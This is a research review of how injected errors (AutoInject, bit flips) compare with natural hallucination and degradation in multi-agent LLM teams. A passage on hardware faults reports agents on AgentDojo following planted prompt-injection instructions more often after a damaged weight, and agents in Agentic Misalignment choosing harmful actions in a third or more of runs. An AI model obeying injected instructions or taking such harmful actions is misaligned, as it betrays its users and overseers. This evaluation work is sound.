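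Giving the reviewer's role to another developer's model should therefore help, but probably less as both models improve. One weakness of the measure, which the paper notes, is that accurate models may agree on near misses without sharing a deeper flaw, since some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. Most agent teams are an extreme case of a shared architecture, since one model plays every role.

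Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues provide some evidence on how hallucination varies with difficulty. They had GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B write about ten topics, and scored 125 answers on each topic. Their hallucination score runs from 0 to 1 and combines each claim's distance from a set of reference facts with a judge model's assessment, so it isn't the share of claims that are false. It averaged 0.27 on photosynthesis and DNA, 0.47 on the Roman Empire and 0.49 on black holes. Factual accuracy was 91% on photosynthesis and 59% on black holes.

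Some of that gap may come from the scoring. A claim with no close match among the reference facts counts against the answer, and a short list of facts covers the Roman Empire less fully than it covers photosynthesis. But the gap is large, and AutoInject doesn't produce a similar one, because it spreads errors over easy and hard tasks alike.

### One agent or all of them

A hallucination starts at one agent, so corrupting one agent seems the natural way to simulate it when the teammates would not have produced the same falsehood. If they would have, the team behaves more as though the error had been in a document they all read. Yu and colleagues compared these two situations in their experiments on localized and common exposure.

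The questions came from HotpotQA, and the six kinds of team were a sequence, a parallel vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a loop with feedback, and a densely linked mesh. With the three Qwen models, common exposure lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, while localized exposure lowered it by only about 2 to 4.

The averages conceal large differences between teams. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the mesh fell from 38% to 8% under common exposure, while the feedback loop fell only from 34% to 28%.

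These errors are also injected. The injector made a small, fluent edit to the text, such as changing a name, relation, date or quantity to create a factual error. The results therefore don't measure how much damage real hallucinations do, but they suggest a range. Where an agent falls in that range depends on how many of its hallucinations its teammates share. Suppose an error confined to one agent lowers the team's score by 3 points and an error its teammates share lowers it by 22. If teammates share half of the agent's hallucinations, the score should fall by about 12 points.

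That estimate is rough, because common exposure also removes the correct fact from the shared text. Agents that hallucinate together may still have the right passage, and one may reread it. The gap also depends on the task and team. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, misinforming all three debaters lowered accuracy about twice as much as misinforming one, a far smaller ratio than in the HotpotQA experiments.

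The mesh team failed 62% of the questions with no injected errors. Injecting an error at a single agent typically lowers the score by a few more points, so the team's natural errors did far more damage than one corrupted member probably would, and the mesh's many links didn't stop them.

One likely cause is missing evidence. Yu and colleagues found an average gain of 19 points from retrieved documents in runs without injected errors, so the teams had evidently been failing partly because no agent had the facts. More discussion can't supply a fact that every agent lacks, and an experiment that corrupts one well-informed agent doesn't reveal this problem.

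### How far to trust the judges

In these experiments, another model usually judges whether a message contains a hallucination. Yu and colleagues audited their judges on 200 pairs of answers, each with one answer from a clean run and one from a run with an injected error. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 graded both answers in each pair, once with instructions to look first at the evidence and once with instructions to look first at the agent's role and at what had changed. The average of the two models' grades served as the reference for cheaper judges.

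The audit used Lin's concordance coefficient, which is 1 when two judges give identical scores and falls if they disagree about either the pattern or the level:

| Comparison | Factual errors | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, two sets of instructions | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro and the reference | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Agreement is lower for hallucinations at every step. This makes sense because a changed date is wrong, whereas deciding that a claim lacks support requires judging how much support is enough. The judges agreed even less consistently on whether an answer was faithful to its sources, and Yu and colleagues treat that measure as secondary.

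The reference also consists of model judgements. If accurate models tend to make the same errors, agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people. A sample of human labels would show whether the judges are correct as well as consistent.

The audit doesn't cover all of the paper's measurements. The experiments on predicting how errors spread used an older scoring procedure, which told the judge which error the injector had intended and instructed it not to treat this as evidence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure was not fully blind. Giving a judge this information can cause large scoring errors. In SSCBench, a judge that knew about the injected fault marked most of the agents that had resisted it as having adopted it. The accuracy losses of 16 to 27 points don't depend on the older procedure, because a separate judge compared the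 final answers with reference answers.

### Repeating and defending a claim

AutoInject puts errors in an agent's messages but doesn't change the agent's abilities. If it makes a loop start at 1 instead of 0 and a tester objects, the coder can reread the task and correct the loop. But a coder that has hallucinated a library function may well write the same function again, because whatever led the model to write it the first time is still there.

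Suppose a tester objects three times and the agent produces a new version each time. If AutoInject corrupts each new version with probability 0.2, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If an agent repeats its hallucination 70% of the time, the chance is 0.7³, or 34%. AutoInject can therefore understate how persistent a hallucination is, but it can also overstate it, because at its default setting it corrupts every version.

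A false claim can persist for reasons unrelated to why it was wrong. In an experiment cited in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, models were less likely to correct a claim when it appeared among their own thoughts. An injector can reproduce this effect by keeping the corrupted message in the agent's history, but it can't reproduce the model's tendency to generate the same false claim from scratch.

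Natural hallucinations don't always survive contact with other agents, though. In the experiments of Jamshidi and colleagues, two or three different models wrote in turn, each reading the original request and all the earlier answers. The hallucination score fell from 0.42 to 0.27 along chains of three and from 0.41 to 0.35 along chains of two. Jamshidi and colleagues also matched individual claims from one answer to the next:

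| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It persisted | 21.3% |
| The next agent made it less wrong | 19.4% |
| The next agent dropped it | 11.4% |
| The next agent made it worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent spoiled or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| The next agent changed it in some other way | 1.6% |

More than half of the claims improved, but some of the fall in the hallucination score comes from making fewer claims. Factual accuracy dropped from 78.9% to 76.9% along the chains of three. A chain that deletes some true claims along with doubtful ones can lower its score without giving the reader better information.

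The main results also confuse an agent's place in the chain with the model that filled it, because GPT-5.3 always wrote first and Llama always wrote last in the chains of three. A separate experiment tried all six orders. These are the averages for each final model:

| Final model | Hallucination score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.27 | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.30 | 77.9% |
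| GPT-5.3 | 0.33 | 79.0% |

GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first and 0.33 when it wrote last. So a little over half of the improvement in the chains of three seems to come from reading other models' drafts, and the rest from ending with a model that scores lower on this measure. The final model with the lowest hallucination score also has the lowest factual accuracy, which is another reason to interpret the score cautiously.

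A model that revised its own answer did less well, scoring 0.37, compared with 0.42 for a single unrevised answer and 0.27 for the chain of three. We would expect this if a model's second attempt shares the weaknesses of its first, but the final models also differed, so the comparison can't show whether that is the reason.

The absolute scores depend heavily on the scoring method. When Jamshidi and colleagues stopped dividing answers into separate claims before scoring them, the chain's score rose from 0.27 to 0.34, nearly as large a change as an extra agent produces. The paper also mentions runs with injected falsehoods but doesn't report their results separately. Separate results would have allowed a direct comparison of injected and natural errors in the same chains.

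### Errors with fitting reasons

An error can be easier to miss when it comes with a fitting explanation. One team overlooked a bug because of a misleading code comment that said only "Corrected the bug". Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six of their systems.

A hallucinating agent doesn't intend to deceive, but its explanation, comments and test cases tend to follow from the same false premise, so they support one another. But AutoInject's isolated errors tend to contradict the text around them, as do Yu and colleagues' small edits when they change one fact and leave text that depends on the original.

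Confidence doesn't separate true claims from false ones very well. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 11.8% for answers given with low confidence and 6.4% for those given with very high confidence. A reviewer who accepted only the very confident answers would still accept a hallucination about one time in sixteen.

### When "hallucination" means a planted claim

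Jamshidi's paper has "hallucination" in its title, but its experiment studied injected false claims rather than natural hallucinations. Six agents, running on different models, discussed 1,317 questions from TruthfulQA and TriviaQA over five rounds. In some runs, a corrupted agent or verifier introduced false claims. The paper measures their spread with a reproduction number, a term from epidemiology. A false claim keeps spreading through the team if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

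In clean runs, the hallucination rate was 0.6% and the team answered 98.2% of questions correctly. Planting false claims raised the hallucination rate to between 9.4% and 14.5%, so nearly all the hallucinations in the attacked runs were planted claims or consequences of them. The paper gives two different reproduction numbers for clean runs, 0.34 in one table and 0.04 in another, but both are well below 1.

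Jamshidi also tested a defence that checks claims against external sources, gives unreliable agents less weight and sometimes isolates them. It lowered the overall hallucination rate from 11.8% to 7.2%, but in clean runs only from 0.6% to 0.4%. The clean runs had too few natural hallucinations to show whether the defence works against them.

The paper concludes that corrupting the verifier destabilises the team most. The attacks also differed in how many false claims they introduced, and this accounts for nearly all of the difference in damage:

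| Source of the false claims | Claims injected | Hallucination rate | Percentage points per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents of six, coordinated | 2,185 | 9.4% | 4.3 |
| One agent of six | 2,720 | 12.8% | 4.7 |
| The verifier | 3,140 | 14.5% | 4.6 |

The verifier did no more harm per claim than a single ordinary agent. A corrupted verifier may still be worse in practice, because it can approve falsehoods from every other agent, but this comparison doesn't show that. An experiment that compares places where errors can enter has to inject the same number of errors at each one.

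### Which bugs AutoInject writes

Results from code would be easier to apply to hallucinating coding agents if AutoInject's bugs resembled the ones that models write on their own. Huang and colleagues argue that their results are representative because their sample of 80 injected bugs, most of them indexing, mathematical or logical errors, covers a broad range of faults. The sample's variety doesn't show that models produce a similar mix of bugs.

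A natural comparison is *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, in which Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) sorted 333 bugs from three older code-writing models into ten patterns. Some of the patterns have a rough counterpart in AutoInject's sample:

| Pattern in model-written code | Nearest type among AutoInject's errors |
|---|---|
| Missing corner case | Indexing and range errors, in part |
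| Non-existent object or wrong attribute | Faulty function calls, in part |
| Silly mistake | Logical errors, in part |
| Misinterpretation of the request | None |
| Code that follows the prompt's examples too closely | None |
| Incomplete program | None |
| Additions that nobody asked for | None |

(The other patterns are syntax errors, which AutoInject can produce on request, and wrong input types.)

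The patterns with no counterpart affect a whole program or involve something missing from it. AutoInject starts from a working line and makes it wrong, so it can't easily reproduce a program that solves a different problem from the one requested. This is the closest thing in code to a hallucination. Every line of such a program may be correct, and a reviewer who checks it line by line will approve it. The two lists use different categories and come from different models, so comparing their percentages would mean little.

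Failures of whole teams differ from injected errors even more. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted natural failures into 14 types under three headings: flaws in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. Agents repeated finished steps, withheld information a teammate needed, or stopped before the task was complete. A corrupted line of code represents none of these directly, and many of them happen between agents, so that no single message contains the mistake.

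Injected errors can evidently match the categories of natural errors and still be unrealistic. Aegis uses these same 14 types, yet training on it barely helped a model identify the faulty agent in natural failures.

### Evidence from software testing

Software engineers faced a similar problem with mutation testing, which is useful only if tests that catch the artificial changes (mutants) also catch real bugs.

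*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants with real faults. It found that tests detected both at similar rates when the kinds of change were chosen carefully and mutants that behaved exactly like the original program were removed. Faults planted by hand were harder to detect than real ones.

AutoInject falls between these methods. It changes single lines, as mutation tools do, but a language model writes the changes, much as a person would when planting a bug. The 2005 results therefore don't predict whether its errors are easier or harder to detect than natural ones. Comparing detection rates for both kinds of error on the same programs would answer this.

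In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined 357 real faults in five open-source Java programs. For 73% of the faults, the test that exposed the fault also caught at least one mutant that the other tests had missed. Another 10% would have required stronger or new kinds of mutant. The remaining 17% had no suitable match. Many of these faults involved a different algorithm or missing code, which are also hard to imitate with AutoInject.

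When a team runs its code, tests compare the output with the expected result in the same way whether an injector or a hallucinating model introduced the bug. If a tester agent has a good set of tests, AutoInject's errors should therefore give a fair idea of how useful those tests are.

This evidence is less encouraging for teams that only read and discuss the code, because a coder's explanation can persuade a reviewing model but has no effect on a test result. Even with tests, if the tester derives its expected results from the same misreading as the coder, the faulty code will pass. The mutation studies mostly used tests that existed independently of the faults, so their results don't cover a tester and a coder that share a hallucination.

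### Which results carry over

Error injection is a better guide to which hallucinations a team will miss than to which it will catch. If an injected error reaches the final result because the tester never receives the task description, a hallucination in the same place will usually get through too, since the tester still has nothing to compare it with. But if the tester catches the injected error, that may be because the error contradicted the surrounding text or fell on an easy task, so the tester could still miss a hallucination.

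Results about routes also apply to agents that hallucinate, because a message travels along the same links whether it contains an injected error or a hallucination. An injection experiment can therefore identify weak points, such as a spare path that branches off too late or a summary that every agent reads, provided it injects the same amount of error at each point it tests.

Failure rates measured with injected errors don't apply to natural errors. In the voting example with errors on the harder half, 32% of the injected errors get past the other two agents, compared with 64% of the natural ones. No general correction factor exists, because the ratio depends on how strongly the agents' errors coincide. The two figures are equal when the errors are independent, and are 20% and 100% when the errors are identical.

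Injection tests can also rank teams incorrectly. Two structures that use the same model and the same roles probably have similarly correlated errors, so an injection test can compare them reasonably well. Comparing a team built on one model with a team built on several is riskier, because the test does not measure the mixed team's main advantage. In the voting example, it would rank the team with identical errors first and the team with independent errors last.

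Even for injected errors, ranking cases by how far the error spreads is easier than predicting the amount of spread. Yu and colleagues tested their model of error spread on ten subject areas and found an average rank correlation of 0.81 between predicted and measured spread. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted amount was off by an average of 0.02 for DNA, where the rank correlation was 0.93, but by 0.39 for photosynthesis, where the correlation was still 0.82.

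Researchers could make injected errors more like natural ones by replaying errors the agent has actually made. They would run the agent alone several times on each question and save its answers and reasoning. For questions it answered both correctly and incorrectly, they would insert a saved wrong answer as its message in one team run and a saved right answer in another. The researchers would still control when the error occurs, but the agent's own model would have written it, with reasoning that supports it, on a question the agent sometimes gets wrong.

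Running AutoInject on the same questions would then show how much easier its errors are to catch. Replay can't cover questions the agent always gets wrong, because the agent never produces a right answer for the paired run. If the teammates use the same model, they are also least likely to help on those questions.

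## What injected errors say about a degraded agent

A degraded agent is one whose ability has dropped for a lasting reason, such as damaged weights, lost context or a weaker model. This affects every later step, whereas an occasional slip spoils one message and makes the agent no more likely to get the next one wrong. Degradation can change the agent's behaviour as well as the content of its messages. The agent may repeat itself, break the format its teammates expect, send nothing, or take much longer over the same work.

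AutoInject imitates only part of a degraded agent's behavior. At its default setting, every message contains errors, but the agent still understands objections, keeps to its format and writes messages of normal length. AutoTransform's agents gradually lose track of the instruction to make errors, as Huang and colleagues report, so they improve over a long conversation, whereas a degraded agent would stay bad or get worse.

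### Damaging the model itself

Researchers with access to a model's weights can degrade it directly. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left the damage in place for the whole run. They chose two bits because error correction in modern graphics processors can repair a single flip. They left the tools and the agent's software intact.

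The experiment covers 218 tasks and 6,814 runs, with 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulty ones per task. The tasks come from three benchmarks:

- **HomeBench**: the agent turns a request into smart-home commands in a single turn.
- **AgentDojo**: the agent uses tools over several turns, and some of the data it reads contains planted instructions that try to take it over.
- **Agentic Misalignment**: the agent makes a consequential decision alone and may choose a harmful action.

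The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, and the damage usually did little to its results. On HomeBench the share of exactly correct answers fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. But a few faults wrecked the run. In what Rubey and colleagues call a *token storm*, the model repeats a single token until it reaches its output limit. These are the errors they counted in the faulty runs on AgentDojo:

| Model | Token storm | Recovered | Malformed tool call | Recovered |
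|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 0% | 11.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 0% | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

No agent recovered from a token storm, because a storm contains no valid action, which makes AgentDojo end the run. After a malformed call, some agents tried again once they noticed that the change they wanted hadn't happened or compared the call with the tool's specification.

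The rates for malformed calls are hard to interpret. The paper's table gives them as shares of faulty runs, but its text gives the same figures as shares of all tool calls. The paper also gives no rate for clean runs. Qwen3.8-27B may write many malformed calls even without a damaged weight, since 61.4% seems too high for one damaged weight to cause.

The faulty runs also produced more output. On HomeBench the average rose by 51.3%, from 1,656 tokens to 2,505, and over all three benchmarks it rose by 38.0%. Most of the increase appears to come from runs that broke down, although Rubey and colleagues attribute it to recovery. Runs with token storms account for 96% of the extra tokens, which leaves about 1.5 of the 38 percentage points for all other runs.

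A program can easily detect a token storm. With other faults, the agent stayed fluent and its actions were valid in form but wrong. For example, it misread a number, made an unjustified change to a transaction, or reported a problem to the wrong person. The paper gives examples of these errors but no count, so readers can't tell how often a degraded agent looks healthy.

On average, the faults barely changed how often the agent followed planted instructions. With Qwen3.6-27B the rate was 32.7% in clean runs and 32.5% in faulty ones, counting only pairs of runs in which the agent did its task correctly. But when Rubey and colleagues replayed one particular fault across all the AgentDojo tasks, successful attacks rose from 31% to 43%, and from 57% to 92% in the tasks set in the workplace chat program Slack. The agent's ordinary task score still rose slightly, from 56% to 58%. They chose this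 fault because it had already led to a successful attack, so it shows how bad a fault can be and is far more harmful than a typical one.

In Agentic Misalignment, the faults raised the rate of harmful actions from 33.3% to 42.2% with Qwen3.6-27B and lowered it slightly with the other two models. Rubey and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more rigorous statistics to distinguish such changes from ordinary variation.

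A damaged weight on a server stays the same in every run until the model is reloaded, and the average effect of thousands of different faults is a poor guide to the effect of that one fault. A test of degradation should therefore sample many faults, keep each one through several tasks, and report the spread of results as well as the average.

All of these runs used single agents. In a team whose roles all run on the same loaded copy of a model, a damaged weight would affect both the coder and the reviewer, causing shared errors that corrupting one member can't reproduce.

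### How a flipped bit spreads

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) examined why the same small fault does nothing in one run and ruins another. They used an injector called LLMFI to trace flipped bits through three small models on 13 tasks. (This is a different Huang from the one who led the AutoInject study.) The study compared *computation faults*, which change one intermediate value once, with *memory faults*, which change a weight and last for the rest of the answer.

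When faults were injected while the model was reading the prompt, memory faults lowered scores on the four tasks with long answers by 1.6 to 2.3 times as many points as computation faults did. On HumanEval, for example, the average score fell from 42.43 to 38.23 with a memory fault and to 40.18 with a computation fault. If a computation fault doesn't change the next token, the model can usually carry on as before, but a memory fault damages a weight that is used in every later calculation. In multiple-choice tasks, where the first token usually determines the answer, each kind of fault lowered scores by less than two points.

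The damage also depended on where and when the fault struck:

- **Position in the number.** Flipping the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit value cut one model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions to 62.79%. Flips at the other positions left it at 80% or more.
- **Position in the model.** Early and middle layers often absorbed a wrong value before it reached the output, while the last three or four had less chance to.
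- **Time.** Errors early in an answer were harder to recover from. In one arithmetic problem, faults at two particular steps lowered accuracy by up to 10%, and faults at most other steps did nothing.

A second flipped bit lowered scores further. Without a fault, Phi, the smallest model, averaged 65.5 over the 13 tasks. Its average fell to 64.0 with one flipped bit in a weight and to 61.9 with two. Faults could also change behaviour, as when the DeepSeek model switched from English to Chinese partway through.

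Most random damage is harmless but a little is disastrous, which is also why the mean number of tokens in the agent experiments rose more than the median. AutoInject's default instead gives every faulty coder the same moderate share of bad lines.

### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent with nothing wrong in its weights can also get worse during a task because it reads its own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this with a deliberately easy task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). The model receives a dictionary that gives each word a number. Each turn, it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total.

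If a model got each step right with a constant probability p, and never corrected itself, it would complete t steps without an error with probability pᵗ. The length at which it succeeds half the time would then be

ln 0.5 / ln p,

or about 69 steps at p = 0.99. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on. One possible cause was the growing length of the conversation, and another was the errors already in it.

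To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an old error didn't automatically make the new answer count as wrong. With an error-free history, any decline had to come from length. Raising the share of errors lowered accuracy further, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Larger model size reduced the effect of length but not self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose.

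A likely reason is that language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, so they tend to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) found a different way for an error to last. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed a long list of records and numbered its answers. Left alone, it made no counting error in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one of the numbers in the model's own history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and had not corrected the count 20 steps later.

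The model still added one correctly at each step. If 100 becomes 110, the next answers are 111, 112 and 113, so a checker who compares each answer with the one before sees nothing wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents' work as "history error accumulation". An early mistake, such as a missing filter in a table, stays in the agent's working material, and later steps treat it as correct. Unlike self-conditioning, this pattern carries an old error forward without adding new ones, but a team would see both as an agent that stays wrong.

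Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in realistic tasks. They read annotated records of failed runs and estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. These estimates rely on manual judgement, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because it never learned to do better.

### Redrawn errors and newer reasoning models

A degraded agent's past errors help predict its next one. AutoInject and Gupta's injector for tool calls don't reproduce this pattern, because both make a fresh random draw each time.

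The agent could still make more errors of its own in response to the injected ones if the corrupted text stays in its history. But at P_m = 1.0, AutoInject rewrites part of every message, so the extra errors are hard to detect from the score.

Newer reasoning models may be less vulnerable. Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out their reasoning before they answer, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't have this effect. Asking them to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because the checks filled up the context. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on earlier ones.

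I wouldn't assume from this that current agents are immune. The result comes from one family of 2025 models adding numbers. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the thinking models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and this task didn't require them to, because all the original words were still there. But a coder on its tenth version of a program has to build on the ninth. Serval's experiments used a model with thinking switched off, so they don't settle the question either.

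### Scattered errors and one unbroken run

Suppose a coder sends 20 versions of a function to a tester and 20% of them are wrong, because the loop skips the first item. In one team the wrong versions are numbers 3, 8, 13 and 18. In another they are numbers 9 to 12. The average rate is the same, but the tester sees something quite different:

| | Scattered: 3, 8, 13, 18 | One run: 9 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
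| Version just before a wrong one | Always correct | Correct before 9, wrong before 10, 11 and 12 |
| Next version after a complaint | Correct | Wrong three times, then correct |
| Most wrong versions among any five in a row | 1 | 4 |
| Result if the tester allows two retries | Every error repaired | Fails at version 11 |

When errors are scattered, a tester who compares each version with the previous one sees a good loop turn bad, and a single complaint is enough. When the errors come in an unbroken run, that comparison reveals the error only at version 9. Each later version in the run matches the one before it, so the tester may begin to doubt that the complaint was correct.

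But the run is easier to recognise as a sign of degradation. A tester who replaces the coder after three wrong versions out of five would do so at version 11, but never in the scattered case. Asking again is the right response to a slip, but a degraded agent's work should go to another agent, so a test with scattered errors will favour teams that only ask again.

Independent draws hardly ever produce this second case. When exactly four of 20 messages are wrong, the four are consecutive only about once in 285 times.

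### Changing the procedure to model degradation

AutoInject needs only modest changes to cover more of this.

**Errors in runs.** Let the chance of an error depend on the previous message. To corrupt a share p of all messages in runs with an average length of L, corrupt the first message with probability p. After a clean message, start a run with probability

p / ((1 − p) × L),

and after a corrupted one, continue the run with probability 1 − 1/L. For p = 0.2 and L = 4, these are 6.25% and 75%. Two retries in a row then fail 56% of the time, compared with 4% for independent draws. (With L = 1.25 the rule turns back into independent draws.)

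Bunching the errors would also leave about 23% of 20-message conversations with no errors, compared with 1% for independent draws. A fair comparison should therefore fix the number of corrupted messages, as in the example above. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* already injects intermittent faults in "temporally correlated bursts" into the exchange between agent and tool, but it explicitly excludes faults inside the model.

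When a run of injected errors starts also matters. According to *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that choose one step at a time rarely recover from an early mistake, while agents that look several steps ahead can recover from mistakes at any point. A researcher should therefore start some runs early and others just before the agent delivers its work.

**A rate that rises.** *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate at reasoning step d as

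ε(d) = ε₀ + γ × d / L_eff,

where ε₀ is the rate at the start, γ sets how fast attention weakens, and L_eff is the number of steps over which the model keeps usable track of its own work. The paper estimates these values from overall accuracy and doesn't measure the error rate at each step, so the straight line is an assumption. An injector can use the same shape. If P_m rises evenly from 1% at the first of 20 messages to 39% at the last, the average is still 20%, but the first ten messages contain one error on average and the last ten contain three.

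Serval's ledger gives a measured example of such a rise. Besides counting, the model had to recognise records it had already seen. Its error rate on recognition rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% in the next 200, while its counting stayed perfect. Some of the rise came from harder cases, because the longest gaps between repeats could occur only late. Still, an agent can get worse at one part of its job and not at others, and a tester who checks only the part that still works will miss the decline.

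**Lost context.** The researcher can remove the task description or the older half of the conversation from what the faulty agent reads, starting at a chosen message, and leave its teammates' copies unchanged. The agent then makes its own errors. Zhang and colleagues include context overflow among the faults in AgentChaosBench, but tools for teams are less advanced for this kind of fault. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) lists memory-related faults as future work. A simpler variant deletes a share P_e of the lines in each message that AutoInject would alter, instead of rewriting them, so teammates receive only part of what the agent wrote.

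Clutter can have a similar effect to loss. When Serval put irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps. Stating the correct number before every record prevented this in all 20, while neutral text of the same length didn't help. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of the 15 runs in which Serval could test it, four stayed correct to the end, four recovered and later went wrong again, five never recovered, and two recovered only briefly or had too few steps left. Testers may therefore need to keep repeating a correction to a degraded agent, and an experiment that stops at the first repair will miss any later relapse.

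If the researcher keeps the corrupted text in the faulty agent's history, they can count the errors the agent adds on its own, especially after injection stops. In the example, version 13 is correct only if the coder ignores the four wrong versions it has just written.

The injector can change an agent's behaviour in some messages by sending nothing, repeating the agent's previous message word for word, or filling the message with one repeated word up to the length limit. The results should then include the tokens and time the team spends as well as its score. Every team should face the same schedule of faults, as the methods compared in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) did.

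Researchers can base AutoInject's settings on measurements of a damaged model. With an open-weight model, they can damage one weight in the copy that plays the coder, leave the other agents on an undamaged copy, and repeat this with many different weights. From the logs, they could calculate the share of wrong messages, the average length of a run of errors, and how often the coder becomes incoherent. If AutoInject with those settings lowers the team's score about as much as the damaged coder does, researchers who can't access a model's weights can reasonably use it as a substitute. Published experiments of this kind on teams are hard to find.
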